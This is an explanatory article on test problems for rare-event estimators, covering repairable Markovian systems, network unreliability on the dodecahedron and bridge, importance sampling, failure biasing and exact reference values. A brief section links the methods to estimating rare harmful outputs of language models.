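# Highly reliable Markovian systems and network unreliability as tests for rare-event estimators

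## What are the two problems, and why test estimators on them?

Reliability theory is the branch of applied mathematics used to calculate how likely a system is to fail from how often its parts fail. For a very dependable system this probability is tiny, and simulation estimates it poorly because the system almost never fails in a simulated run. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have designed special estimators for such cases and repeatedly tested them on two families of problems. In the first, a system's components fail rarely and are repaired quickly, and the goal is to estimate the probability that the system fails before all its components are working again. In the second, the links of a communication network fail at random, and the goal is to estimate the probability that two given nodes are disconnected.

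### A computer under repair

*Techniques for Fast Simulation of Models of Highly Dependable Systems* (Nicola, Shahabuddin and Nakayama, 2001) describes a computer that many papers have used as an example. It has four processors of each of two types, two sets of two controllers, and six clusters of four disks, 36 components in all. A processor fails on average once in 1,000 hours, a controller once in 20,000 and a disk once in 60,000. One repairer picks failed units at random and takes one or two hours on average to fix each, depending on the kind of fault. The computer keeps running as long as it has one working processor of each type, one working controller in each set and three working disks in each cluster (every disk's data is also stored on its neighbours).

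All the lifetimes and repair times in this model are memoryless, so a disk that has run for five years is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. Predicting what happens next therefore requires only the present state of the components. Such a process is called a Markov chain, and when components fail at rates far below their repair rates, the model is a highly reliable Markovian system. We want to estimate the probability that the computer, starting with every component working, goes down before every component works again. The process starts afresh each time it returns to that fully working state, and the period between two such returns is called a regeneration cycle. Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2018), in *Path-ZVA*, note that renewal theory turns this probability into the figures engineers want, such as the mean time to failure.

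The rates above give a rough idea of its size. With everything running, some component fails about every 116 hours. In 93% of cases it is a processor, which leaves three others of its type. In the other 7% it is a disk or a controller, and the computer goes down if another disk in the same cluster, or the other controller of the pair, fails before the repair is finished. In both cases the rate of that second failure is 1 in 20,000 per hour, and a repair takes an hour or two. Multiplying the 7% by the chance of a second failure during the repair gives about 5 breakdowns in a million cycles, or one in roughly 2,500 years.

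### A network between two nodes

The network problem has no clock. Tuffin (2016), in *Some applications of importance sampling to dependability analysis*, sets it up as a graph whose links fail independently of each other, each with its own probability. One of its examples is the dodecahedron, the solid with twelve five-sided faces: 20 nodes at the corners, 30 links along the edges, three links at every node. A trial decides for each link whether it works and then checks whether any working route still joins two chosen nodes, A and B. The rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of working and failed links is the structure function, φ. Setting φ(x) = 1 when combination x separates A from B, the two-terminal unreliability is

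u = Σ φ(x) · P(x),

where the sum runs over every combination. For 30 links that means 2³⁰ terms, about a billion; for 100 links it means about 10³⁰. The two-terminal problem is a special case of a more general one, which *Principled Network Reliability Approximation* (2018) defines for any chosen set of nodes that must stay connected.

If every link in the dodecahedron fails with probability 0.001, Tuffin puts the probability that A and B are disconnected at about 2.0 in a billion. The most likely ways to separate them are to lose all three links at A or all three at B, each with probability 0.001³, or one in a billion. Each of these sets of links is a minimal cut, meaning that the system fails if the whole set fails, but not if only a smaller part of it fails alone.

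### What crude Monte Carlo costs

The obvious way to estimate such a probability is to run the system as it is, many times, and report the fraction of runs that fail. This is crude Monte Carlo. It is right on average, and its trouble lies in the scatter. Write γ for the true probability. Each run yields 1 or 0, so its standard deviation σ is √(γ(1−γ)), and its relative error, the standard deviation divided by the true value, is

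σ/γ = √((1−γ)/γ) ≈ 1/√γ.

When γ is 2 in a billion, the relative error per run is about 22,000. Averaging n runs divides the relative error by √n, so getting it down to 10% takes about 50 billion runs. An estimator with a relative error of 1 per run would need only 100. A hypothetical estimator that returned 2γ half the time and 0 the other half would have that relative error, however small γ was. At a million runs a second, 50 billion runs take 14 hours, which might be acceptable. If the link failure probability is lowered to 0.0001, γ falls to 2 in a trillion and the same accuracy takes 19 months.

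Stopping early is unlikely to give even a rough answer either. Rubino and Tuffin (2009), in *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation*, point out that a single failure takes 1/γ runs on average, which is 500 million for the dodecahedron. If no failure occurs, the usual formula gives an estimate of zero with a confidence interval from zero to zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. A simulation of a million runs would end that way 998 times out of 1,000, and the other two times its estimate would be at least 500 times too high. Reijsbergen and colleagues had the same problem with a small repairable system. Crude Monte Carlo gave them a usable estimate when the probability was one in a thousand, but no estimate at all when it was one in a million.

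### Importance sampling

The main remedy is to simulate a different system, one in which failure is common, and then correct for the change. Let P(ω) be the original probability of a run ω and Q(ω) its probability under the altered rules. Importance sampling draws runs from Q, and gives each failing run the weight

L(ω) = P(ω)/Q(ω),

the likelihood ratio. Runs that do not fail count as zero, and the estimate is the average over all runs. It is right on average because Q cancels: summing Q(ω) · P(ω)/Q(ω) over the failing runs leaves the sum of P(ω), which is γ. The only condition is that Q must not rule out any failing run that P allows. In practice L is a product of simple factors, one for each random choice in the run, so a program can update it as it goes along.

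On the dodecahedron, suppose every link really fails with probability 0.001 but the simulation uses 0.1. A and B then lose contact about once in 345 runs instead of once in 500 million. A run in which only the three links at A fail, or only the three at B, gets the weight (0.001/0.1)³ × (0.999/0.9)²⁷, or about 1.7 in 100,000. Most other failing runs have more broken links and much smaller weights, so nearly all of the estimate comes from these runs, about one in 8,600. The relative error per run is still high, at about 90, but an estimate with a 10% relative error takes about 800,000 runs instead of 50 billion.

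Making failure common is not enough, and Nicola and colleagues warn that a badly chosen Q can increase the variance substantially. Suppose someone raised the failure probability of the three links at A but not of those at B. The simulation would produce many failures, all with similar weights, and the estimate would settle near one in a billion with a narrow confidence interval. The true value is two in a billion. The missing half comes from runs in which the links at B fail, which the altered simulation almost never produces, and nothing in the output shows that they are missing.

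For the computer, failure biasing is the counterpart of raising link failure probabilities. It raises the chance that the next event is a failure rather than a repair.

### Bounded and vanishing relative error

To compare estimators in general, not just at one value of γ, theorists add a rarity parameter ε to the model. This small number scales the components' failure rates or failure probabilities, so that γ(ε) goes to zero as ε does. For the dodecahedron, ε can be the failure probability of each link. For repairable systems, Nicola and colleagues write the failure rate of each component type as a constant times a power of ε, while repair rates stay fixed. Different powers allow some components to be much more reliable than others, such as disks that are an order of magnitude more reliable than processors.

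L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues (2010), in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, give the formal definitions. An estimator with mean γ(ε) and standard deviation σ(ε) has bounded relative error if

lim sup σ(ε)/γ(ε) < ∞ as ε → 0,

and vanishing relative error if

lim σ(ε)/γ(ε) = 0 as ε → 0.

With a bounded relative error, a fixed number of runs gives a fixed relative precision however rare the failure becomes. Crude Monte Carlo lacks the property, since its relative error grows like 1/√γ. The clumsy scheme that sets every link to 0.1 has it on the dodecahedron, as a direct calculation from Tuffin's probabilities shows:

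| Link failure probability ε | Probability that A and B lose contact | Relative error per run, crude Monte Carlo | Relative error per run, all links raised to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | 19 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 695 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 2.01 × 10⁻⁹ | 22,300 | 90 |
| 0.0001 | 2.00 × 10⁻¹² | 707,000 | 92 |

The last column levels off just below 93. A bound of 93 is large, but the definition does not require a small one. The definition also does not account for how long each run takes, so a fair comparison has to multiply the variance by the computing time per run.

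Vanishing relative error is a much stronger property, because a given precision takes fewer runs as failure becomes rarer. L'Ecuyer and colleagues prove that an estimator can have it only if its sampling rule approaches zero-variance sampling, which alters the probabilities so that every run returns exactly γ. Zero-variance sampling can't be used directly because it requires the probability of eventual failure from every state, and knowing those probabilities would make simulation unnecessary. Good estimators therefore approximate these probabilities.

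### What makes a good test

The half-blind scheme above, which ignores B's links, shows why a test problem needs a known answer. Its estimates have little scatter, so it looks excellent. Only someone who knows that the probability is 2 in a billion, not 1 in a billion, can see the fault. For small and regular systems, we can compute the true value exactly.

A test problem also needs a parameter that makes failure rarer without changing anything else, and ε is that parameter. The dodecahedron has the same 30 links and the same minimal cuts in every row of the table. When ε is 0.1, crude Monte Carlo can check a new estimator in tens of thousands of runs. Reducing ε then shows how the same estimator behaves where crude Monte Carlo no longer works. But ε is a theoretical device. A real computer has fixed failure rates, and Reijsbergen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of ε for such a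 system is arbitrary.

The problems also test how well an estimator handles a system's structure. In the computer, processors account for 93% of failures but matter little, because all four of one type must be down at once to stop the machine. The dominant paths, the routes to breakdown whose probability has the largest order in ε, usually depend on the wiring and repair rules as well as the failure rates. Speeding up all failures in proportion would produce mostly processor failures, and the two-disk and two-controller routes would remain rare. An estimator passes the test when its altered probabilities favour the right routes in the right proportions, without the experimenter specifying them by hand.

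### Repairable and static systems

Nicola and colleagues call the computer a dynamic system and the two-terminal network a static one, because only the computer's state changes over time. This difference affects nearly everything about an estimator's design. Each trial of the network draws 30 random yes-or-no values. The order of the draws doesn't affect the answer, and the likelihood ratio has at most 30 factors.

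A regeneration cycle has no fixed length, and the order of events matters. The computer stops if a second disk in a cluster fails before the repairer has fixed the first. A cycle can contain many failures and repairs, and every event adds a factor to the likelihood ratio. Nicola and colleagues report that the variance of the ratio grows roughly exponentially with the number of events. That is a good reason to study one cycle at a time, since most cycles in a highly reliable system consist of a single failure and a single repair.

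The repair policy can also greatly increase the number of states in a model. Reijsbergen and colleagues studied a database system with processors, controllers and disks, much like the computer above. Its model has 421,875 states under some repair policies, but more than 2.1 billion if the repairer serves failed parts in order of arrival, because the model must then include that order.

The two kinds of problem overlap, because the static one can be treated as a short process with at most one step per link. Tuffin's estimator does this by sampling the links of a network one after another and adjusting each link's altered probability according to which links have already failed.

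### Why people who study AI models care

Rare failures of AI models raise the same difficulty. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, at which a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would occur some 2,500 times daily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) already uses importance sampling, with likelihood ratios between a second model and the one under study, to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given query. Known answers are much scarcer for language models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, took their reference values from running small models on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion. Their rarest targets, near one in a billion, would occur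 about four times in such a sample, so the reference value itself has a relative error of roughly 50%. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, add that nobody could establish such reference values by plain sampling in realistic deployment, and that some estimators return zero for the rarest targets. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, constructed more than 300 test events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose reference probabilities they could estimate independently. The failure probability of a dodecahedron network is available to many digits, and an estimator that misses half of it would probably do no better on problems where nobody can check the answer.

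## How are the exact answers computed?

The exact answer for a repairable system comes from solving a set of linear equations, one for each state of the system. For a network, it comes from adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of failed links that separate the two nodes. Both calculations fit on half a page for a small system, but they grow very quickly with the number of components.

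### One equation per state

Let γ(x) be the probability that a system now in state x fails before all its components work again. The next event, a failure or a repair, takes the system to some state z with probability p(x,z). Since the process is memoryless,

γ(x) = Σ p(x,z) · γ(z),

where the sum runs over the possible next states, γ equals 1 in every failed state, and γ equals 0 once everything works again. These are the first-step equations. The probability p(x,z) is the rate of the move from x to z divided by the total rate of all moves out of x. How long the system stays in each state does not matter.

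A reduced version of an example from Reijsbergen and colleagues shows the method. The system has two types of component, with two units of each. One unit of each type runs while the other waits as a spare, and a running unit fails at rate ε. Each type has its own repairer, who fixes one unit at a time at rate 1. The system goes down when both units of either type have failed.

By symmetry there are only two unknowns. Call a the probability of failing when one unit is out, and b the probability when one unit of each type is out. When one unit is out, three events compete. The spare that has taken over can fail, at rate ε, which brings the system down. The running unit of the other type can fail, also at rate ε, which leaves one unit of each type out. Or the repairer can finish, at rate 1, which ends the cycle safely. The rates add up to 1 + 2ε, so

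a = (ε + ε·b) / (1 + 2ε).

When one unit of each type is out, either running unit can fail and either repairer can finish, so

b = (2ε + 2a) / (2 + 2ε).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

a = ε(1 + 2ε) / (1 + 2ε + 2ε²).

Every cycle begins with the failure of one unit, so a is also the cycle probability. At ε = 0.01 it equals 0.009998, which is about 2ε³ less than ε. It is close to ε because, on the dominant path, one unit fails and then its spare fails before the repair, and the second step has a probability of about ε.

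Reijsbergen and colleagues use four units of each type, which raises the number of unknowns from two to nine. The dominant path then includes three further failures in a row, so the leading term is ε³. Their best estimate at ε = 0.01 is 1.000 × 10⁻⁶, which matches the leading term.

### From one cycle to years of service

The cycle probability leads to the mean time to failure in one more step. Let m be the average time until the system either fails or returns to full health, and M the mean time to failure. With probability 1 − γ the system returns to full health and the wait starts again, so M = m + (1 − γ)M, which gives

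M = m/γ.

First-step equations also give m if each one includes the average time spent in its state. In the example with ε = 0.01, m is 50.99, of which 50 is the wait for the first failure. M is then about 5,100 times the average repair time, or about seven months if the average repair takes an hour. As an independent check, one type alone has a mean time to failure of (1 + 2ε)/ε², or 10,200 average repair times, and a system with two such types should fail about twice as often.

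The quantity m does not depend on rare events, so crude Monte Carlo can estimate it accurately in a few thousand runs. Only γ is hard to estimate, which is why the methods in this field focus on it.

Unavailability is the long-run share of time the system is down. Reijsbergen and colleagues write it as E(Z)/E(D), where D is the length of a whole cycle, including any outage, and Z is the downtime in that cycle. They estimate E(D) by crude Monte Carlo and derive E(Z) from their estimate of γ. In the small example, if the other type keeps running and failing during an outage, E(D) is 51.02 and E(Z) is 0.0101, so the system is down for about 2 hours in every 10,000.

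### Too many states

The Distributed Database System is a benchmark from the 1970s. The version that Reijsbergen and colleagues study has two processors, two pairs of controllers, and six clusters of six disks. The system fails when both processors fail, both controllers in a pair fail, or four disks in one cluster fail. The processor pair and each controller pair can have zero, one or two failed units, and each disk cluster can have zero to four failed disks. This gives 3³ × 5⁶ = 421,875 states, with one equation for each.

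Textbook elimination would need 1.4 terabytes of memory if it stored every coefficient. Almost all the coefficients are zero, however, because at most 18 events can happen in any state. PRISM is a model checker, a program that computes the probabilities of events in a system that its user describes formally. It finds the answer numerically, by methods such as Gauss–Seidel, which starts from a trial solution and improves it in repeated sweeps over the equations. Reijsbergen and colleagues report that PRISM usually needed less than a second. They compared four repair rules, with these results at ε = 0.01:

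| Repair rule | States | Probability of failure in a cycle | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repairer for each component type | 421,875 | 1.790 × 10⁻⁵ | PRISM |
| One repairer, processors first | 421,875 | 1.798 × 10⁻⁵ | PRISM |
| One repairer, disks first | 421,875 | 1.367 × 10⁻⁴ | PRISM |
| One repairer, first come, first served | 2,123,047,371 | 1.304 × 10⁻⁴ (±6%) | simulation |

A hand calculation explains the first row. Each processor and controller fails at rate ε²/2, and its repair takes one time unit on average. Each disk fails at rate ε²/6, and its repair takes 1/ε units on average, or 100 here. A processor or controller is the first to fail in one cycle in three, and its twin fails during the repair with probability ε²/2, which contributes ε²/6, or 1.667 × 10⁻⁵. Otherwise a disk fails first. During its slow repair, a processor or controller pair can fail, which adds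 about ε³, or three more disks in the same cluster can fail, which adds about (5/27)ε³. The total is 1.785 × 10⁻⁵, within 0.3% of PRISM's value. At ε = 0.003 the same formula gives 1.532 × 10⁻⁶, which matches PRISM to four digits.

The third row is almost eight times higher because a single repairer who always attends to disks first may be busy for 100 time units while a processor waits. The same thing happens under first come, first served. That rule has many more states because k failed parts can have failed in k! different orders. Storing one number for each of the 2.1 billion states takes 17 gigabytes, and storing the equations takes many times more. PRISM's modelling language also has no lists, which makes the queue hard to describe. Reijsbergen and colleagues therefore had only a simulation result for this rule, with no exact value to check it against.

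Exact answers were useful where they were available. At ε = 0.1, with a repairer for each type, the simulation gave 2.997 × 10⁻³ with a 95% interval of ±6.8%, while PRISM gave 3.441 × 10⁻³, a gap of more than four standard errors. The estimator was designed for small ε, and without PRISM's answer its interval would have looked reasonable.

### Too many time scales

Rates that differ by many orders of magnitude can also slow an iterative solver, even when the system has only a handful of states. Reijsbergen and colleagues give an example in which the repairer for one type of unit waits until two units are out. While one unit of that type is broken, units of the other type repeatedly fail and get repaired, and nothing else happens for a long time. In the most extreme version, the chance of leaving this loop on each round is about ε, so at ε = 10⁻⁵ the system goes round about 100,000 times before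 leaving.

Gauss–Seidel follows the loop about one round per sweep, so each sweep removes only a fraction ε of the remaining error. Six correct digits take more than a million sweeps. A solver that stops as soon as a sweep changes the answer by less than one part in a million would give an answer about a tenth too low here. Treating the loop as a geometric series and replacing it with its sum avoids this problem. Reijsbergen and colleagues do this automatically before simulating.

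Rounding also causes large errors if a program computes a tiny γ by subtracting the probability of a safe return from 1. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so if γ is 10⁻¹², only about four accurate digits remain. Solving for γ directly avoids this loss.

### The five-link bridge

The standard small network example is the bridge, in which nodes A and B each have links to both C and D, and a fifth link joins C to D. Each link fails with probability q. In a university lecture on network reliability, Xing (2022) lists four ways to compute the exact answer for two terminals, all of which can be tried on a network as small as the bridge: enumerating the states, using cut sets or path sets, transforming the graph, and building a binary decision diagram.

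Five links have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of working and failed. Sorting them by the number of failed links gives the following counts, with probabilities for q = 0.01:

| Failed links | Combinations | Combinations that separate A from B | Their total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1.9406 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 7.841 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.95 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

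With three failed links, the only combinations that keep A and B in contact are the two that leave the route through C or the route through D intact. The sum is

u = 2q²(1−q)³ + 8q³(1−q)² + 5q⁴(1−q) + q⁵ = 2q² + 2q³ − 5q⁴ + 2q⁵,

or 2.0195 in 10,000 at q = 0.01.

The second method starts from the bridge's four minimal cuts. Two of them are the pair of links at A and the pair at B. The other two have three links each, with AC, CD and DB in one and AD, CD and CB in the other. A and B are disconnected exactly when all the links of at least one cut have failed. Adding the four cuts' failure probabilities gives 2q² + 2q³, which is slightly too high because it counts a combination of failed links twice if it contains two cuts.

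Inclusion–exclusion corrects for this. It subtracts the probability that both cuts fail for every pair of cuts, then adds back the probability that all three fail for every triple, and so on. In the bridge, five of the six pairs contain four links and the sixth contains all five, so the pairs contribute −5q⁴ − q⁵. Each of the four triples contains all five links, so the triples contribute 4q⁵. The full set of four cuts also contains all five links and contributes −q⁵. The total is 2q² + 2q³ − 5q⁴ + 2q⁵, as before.

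Stopping after the first sum always gives an upper bound, here 2.02 × 10⁻⁴, and stopping after subtracting the pairs always gives a lower bound, here 2.019499 × 10⁻⁴. Together they determine the answer to within about 0.03%. The full calculation has 2ᶜ − 1 terms for c minimal cuts, which is 15 terms for four cuts but about 10³⁰ for 100.

A neater variant, which reliability engineers call a sum of disjoint products, splits the event into pieces that cannot overlap. For the bridge, the first piece is that both links at A fail, with probability q². The second is that both links at B fail but not both at A, with probability q²(1 − q²). Each three-link cut adds a piece in which its own links fail and the other two work, with probability q³(1 − q)². The four pieces add up to the same polynomial, with no corrections for overlap.

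### Factoring and reductions

Factoring picks one link and splits the problem in two. If the link works, its two end nodes behave as one node and can be merged. If it has failed, it can be deleted. With G·e for the network after merging and G∖e for the network after deletion,

u(G) = (1 − q) · u(G·e) + q · u(G∖e).

*Exact two-terminal reliability of some directed networks* (Tanguy, 2008) gives a more general formula, with a third term for node failure.

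Factoring saves work because the smaller networks often simplify. Without simplification, repeated factoring would amount to full enumeration. Tuffin replaces two links between the same two nodes with one link that fails with probability q₁q₂. He also replaces two links in a row with one that fails with probability 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂), provided the node between them has no other link and is not A or B.

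The bridge calculation is shorter if we split on whether the link CD works. If it works, C and D merge and the network becomes two parallel pairs in series, with unreliability 1 − (1 − q²)² = 2q² − q⁴. If it has failed, two separate two-link routes remain, with unreliability (2q − q²)². Weighting these by 1 − q and q, respectively, gives the same polynomial as before, with two cases instead of 32.

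Some networks cannot be reduced at first. The dodecahedron, for example, has no parallel links, and every node has exactly three links. Deleting any link leaves the nodes at its ends with two links each, and the reductions can then begin.

Another transformation, which works where those two fail, replaces a triangle of links with a three-pointed star around a new node. Tanguy uses it in *Exact solutions for the two- and all-terminal reliabilities of a simple ladder* to solve a whole family of networks. The star must preserve the probability that each pair of corners is connected and the probability that all three are. That makes four conditions, but the star has only three links, so the new node needs its own reliability.

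### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram enumerates combinations of working and failed links without repeating calculations. The method takes the links in a fixed order and branches on whether each one works. Whenever two partial combinations leave the same problem to solve, it merges them.

Suppose the order for the bridge is AC, AD, CD, CB, DB. After the first two links, the result depends only on which of C and D are connected to A and on the remaining links. If neither is connected, A and B are already separated. If both are, the state of CD makes no difference and the diagram skips it. Later, several paths reach a point where the result depends only on whether DB works, so they share one branching point. The finished diagram has eight branching points, while a full tree covering all 32 combinations would have 31.

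The calculation then runs backwards through the diagram. The last branching point has a failure probability of q. The point where C and D are both connected to A has q², because both remaining links must fail. The failure probability at each earlier point is a weighted average of those at the two points it leads to, as in the first-step equations for repairable systems, and the value at the top is 2q² + 2q³ − 5q⁴ + 2q⁵. Since the diagram does not depend on q, a program can reuse it for any link probabilities, including unequal ones.

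The diagram's size depends mainly on how many nodes lie on the border between the links already processed and those still to come, because the program has to track which border nodes are connected to each other and to A. The border stays small in a long, narrow network, however many links it has, but grows in a dense mesh, where the number of possible groupings increases very rapidly. A related measure from graph theory, treewidth, describes how closely a graph resembles a tree. *An Efficient Algorithm for Computing* (2017) presents an exact algorithm for network reliability with treewidth as its parameter, and finds that subway and transit networks often have a small treewidth.

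### Why no method is fast on every network

All these methods can take exponential time in the worst case, and there is a strong reason to think this is unavoidable. If every link fails with probability ½, all combinations are equally likely, and the unreliability is the number of combinations that separate A from B, divided by 2 to the power of the number of links. For the bridge it is 16/32, or ½. Computing the unreliability of a network is therefore at least as hard as counting its separating combinations.

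Checking a single combination is easy, since a program can follow working links outward from A and see whether it reaches B. Counting problems like this one, whose individual solutions are easy to check, belong to a class called #P (pronounced "sharp P"). A problem in #P is #P-complete if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. *Principled Network Reliability Approximation* lists the two-terminal problem among the known #P-complete ones. A fast exact method for all networks would also prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

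Tanguy notes that the problem remains #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in the class #P, even when the network can be drawn without crossing links, the nodes never fail, and every link has the same reliability. Researchers are therefore interested in approximations, including some with a guaranteed limit on their error.

But these results describe how the work grows over all possible networks. They don't make any particular network of 30 links hard.

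### The dodecahedron's exact values

*Reliability Estimation for Networks with Minimal Flow Demand and Random Link Capacities* (2018) describes the dodecahedron as a standard benchmark in the field. A program that checks a million of the network's 2³⁰ combinations of working and failed links per second finishes in 18 minutes. If the program counts the separating combinations with three failed links, with four, and so on, one run gives the answer for every value of ε.

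The first few counts can be worked out by hand. With A and B at opposite corners, the smallest minimal cuts are these:

| Links in the cut | Number of minimal cuts | What the cut isolates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | A alone or B alone |
| 4 | 6 | A or B together with one neighbour |
| 5 | 24 | A or B within a connected group of three nodes, or within a whole five-sided face |
| 6 | 126 | A or B within a larger group, up to half of the solid |

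Inclusion–exclusion turns these into a series,

u = 2ε³ + 6ε⁴ + 18ε⁵ + 89ε⁶ + …,

in which the later coefficients are smaller than the number of cuts because of overlaps. The three-link cut at A and the four-link cut around A and one neighbour cover five links between them, for example. There are six such pairs, and subtracting them takes 24 down to 18.

The series is accurate when ε is small. Tuffin's figures for this network are sampling estimates, and all of them agree with it:

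| ε | First four terms of the series | Tuffin's estimate | Tuffin's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0619 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0678 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0611 to 2.0744 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.001 | 2.0060 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0076 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0053 to 2.0099 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.0001 | 2.0006 × 10⁻¹² | 2.0007 × 10⁻¹² | 2.0000 to 2.0014 × 10⁻¹² |

The value of 2.07 × 10⁻⁶ quoted earlier for ε = 0.01 is therefore about 0.4% too high. That error doesn't matter when judging an estimator with a 10% error, but it is too large when looking for a bias of 0.1%. At ε = 0.1 the four terms add up to 2.87 × 10⁻³, but they shrink too slowly for the remaining terms to be negligible, so computing the answer to many digits requires the full count.

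Reductions give exact answers for much larger networks. Tuffin also tests three dodecahedra connected in parallel between A and B, a network of 90 links with about 10²⁷ combinations of working and failed links. A and B lose contact only if all three dodecahedra fail. Each fails independently with probability u, so the exact answer is u³. At ε = 0.01 that is 8.766 × 10⁻¹⁸, and Tuffin's estimate is 8.7655 × 10⁻¹⁸. Three dodecahedra in series fail with probability 1 − (1 − u)³, or about 3u. One can build larger test problems with known answers the same way, although a network of identical independent blocks may be an easier test than its size suggests.

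### Ladders of any length

Some families of networks have exact formulas for every size. A ladder has two rails and a row of rungs between them. If A joins both rails at one end and B joins both at the other, a ladder of n steps has 2n rail links and n − 1 rungs, and the bridge is the case n = 2. Tanguy found that adding a step to a ladder changes three numbers by a fixed linear rule. The ladder's reliability is therefore a product of 3 × 3 matrices, one for each step, so a spreadsheet can compute it. The method works even if the links and nodes all have different reliabilities.

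For nodes that never fail and links that all fail with probability q, the formula for the unreliability begins

u = n·q² + 2(n − 1)·q³ − ½n(n + 3)·q⁴ + ….

The first term counts the ways to lose both rails in the same step. The second counts the ways to lose one rail in one step, the other rail in the next step, and the rung between them. For n = 2, the terms are 2q² + 2q³ − 5q⁴, as in the bridge.

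In a long ladder, each further step multiplies the reliability by nearly the same factor, which is 0.988 when links work with probability 0.9. At that probability, a ladder with 100 rungs and 298 links has a reliability of about 0.304 when A and B are at diagonally opposite corners. A ladder of that size has too many possible states to enumerate. Tanguy found that the formula matched published results from decision diagrams for ladders with 20 and 100 rungs.

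### Mistakes in reference values

Exact formulas are also a check on numbers that people have used in their place. In the Brecht–Colbourn ladder, each node in a row has links to the next node and to the one after that. Researchers had used a version with 25 nodes and 47 links to compare lower bounds on reliability. Tanguy, in *Exact solutions for the two- and all-terminal reliabilities of the Brecht-Colbourn ladder*, believed that the exact polynomial had been available only for 10 nodes. The formula in that paper covers any number, and Tanguy set its values beside three published bounds. The best of the three compares as follows:

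| Probability that a link works | Best lower bound on reliability | Exact reliability | Unreliability implied by the bound | Exact unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.054681 | 0.625163 | 0.945 | 0.375 |
| 0.80 | 0.430912 | 0.773696 | 0.569 | 0.226 |
| 0.90 | 0.896659 | 0.958806 | 0.103 | 0.041 |
| 0.99 | 0.999524 | 0.999778 | 0.00048 | 0.00022 |

Tanguy calls the best bound rather good when links are very reliable, and for reliability it is, since 0.9995 and 0.9998 are close. The last two columns matter more for rare-event work, and there the bound is still off by a factor of more than two in the bottom row. A researcher who used it as the reference value would conclude that a good estimator was badly biased.

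An exact formula can also give a wrong answer because of rounding error. The polynomial for the 25-node ladder, written in powers of the link reliability p, has coefficients of alternating sign as large as 175 billion, and its terms must cancel to leave a number below 1. In double precision, the rounding error on the largest terms alone is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If links fail with probability 0.001, the true unreliability is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the error can be ten times as large as the answer.

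Counting the combinations of failed links that separate the two ends avoids the problem. Tanguy also gives the number of working combinations for each number of failed links. With two failures, 1,079 of the 1,081 combinations still connect the ends, so 2 separate them. With three failures, 16,103 of the 16,215 combinations still connect the ends, so 112 separate them. The unreliability is found by multiplying each count of separating combinations by the probability of each such combination, then adding the results for two failures, three, four and so on. Every term is positive, so the sum keeps nearly all its digits however small q becomes.

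## How was bounded relative error proved for repairable systems?

The database system with first come, first served repair had only a simulated answer. For systems of that size, confidence in a simulation has to come from a proof about the estimator. Most of the early theory concerned failure biasing, which makes failures more likely while something is under repair. E. E. Lewis and F. Böhm introduced it in 1984, in a paper on Markov unreliability models in a nuclear engineering journal. It often cut the variance by orders of magnitude, but it remained largely a heuristic. In *Importance Sampling for the Simulation of Highly Reliable Markovian Systems* (1994), Shahabuddin proved that the original form of failure biasing may lack bounded relative error on a large class of systems, and that a modified form has it in general. Heidelberger, Nicola and Shahabuddin trace the proof for the modified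 form to Shahabuddin's work of 1990 and 1991.

### Simple and balanced failure biasing

When some units have failed, the next event is almost always a repair. Failure biasing gives failures a fixed total probability ρ, often one half, and leaves 1 − ρ for repairs. The original form, simple failure biasing, divides ρ among the possible failures in proportion to their original probabilities. Shahabuddin's modification, balanced failure biasing, divides it equally among them.

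As before, p(x,z) is the original probability of a move from state x to state z. Write p_F(x) for the total probability of all failures from x, p_R(x) for the total probability of all repairs, and n(x) for the number of different failures that can happen next. L'Ecuyer and Tuffin (2008), in *Approximating zero-variance importance sampling in a reliability setting*, give formulas that amount to these:

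| Next event | Simple failure biasing | Balanced failure biasing |
|---|---|---|
| A failure while something is under repair | ρ · p(x,z) / p_F(x) | ρ / n(x) |
| A repair | (1 − ρ) · p(x,z) / p_R(x) | (1 − ρ) · p(x,z) / p_R(x) |
| The first failure of a cycle | p(x,z), unchanged | 1 / n(x) |

At the start of a cycle there is nothing to repair, so the next event must be a failure. Simple biasing therefore does not change the transition probabilities at that step.

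Nakayama, in *Asymptotics of Likelihood Ratio Derivative Estimators*, recommends a ρ between 0.5 and 0.9 based on extensive experiments. Nicola and colleagues warn that a value too close to 1 can raise the variance, even to infinity. This is because a repair has an original probability close to 1 and an altered probability of about 1 − ρ, so each repair multiplies the run's weight by about 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99, three repairs multiply the weight by about a million.

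### A system on which simple biasing fails

A system with two types of unit is enough to separate the two forms. It has one unit of type B, which fails at rate ε² and whose failure alone stops the system. It also has three units of type A, which run one at a time. The running unit fails at rate ε, and the system stops if all three have failed. A repairer fixes one unit at a time at rate 1.

Let a be the probability of breaking down before full health when one unit of A is out, and b the same probability when two are out. The first-step equations are

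γ = (ε + a) / (1 + ε),

a = (ε² + ε·b) / (1 + ε + ε²),

b = (ε + ε² + a) / (1 + ε + ε²).

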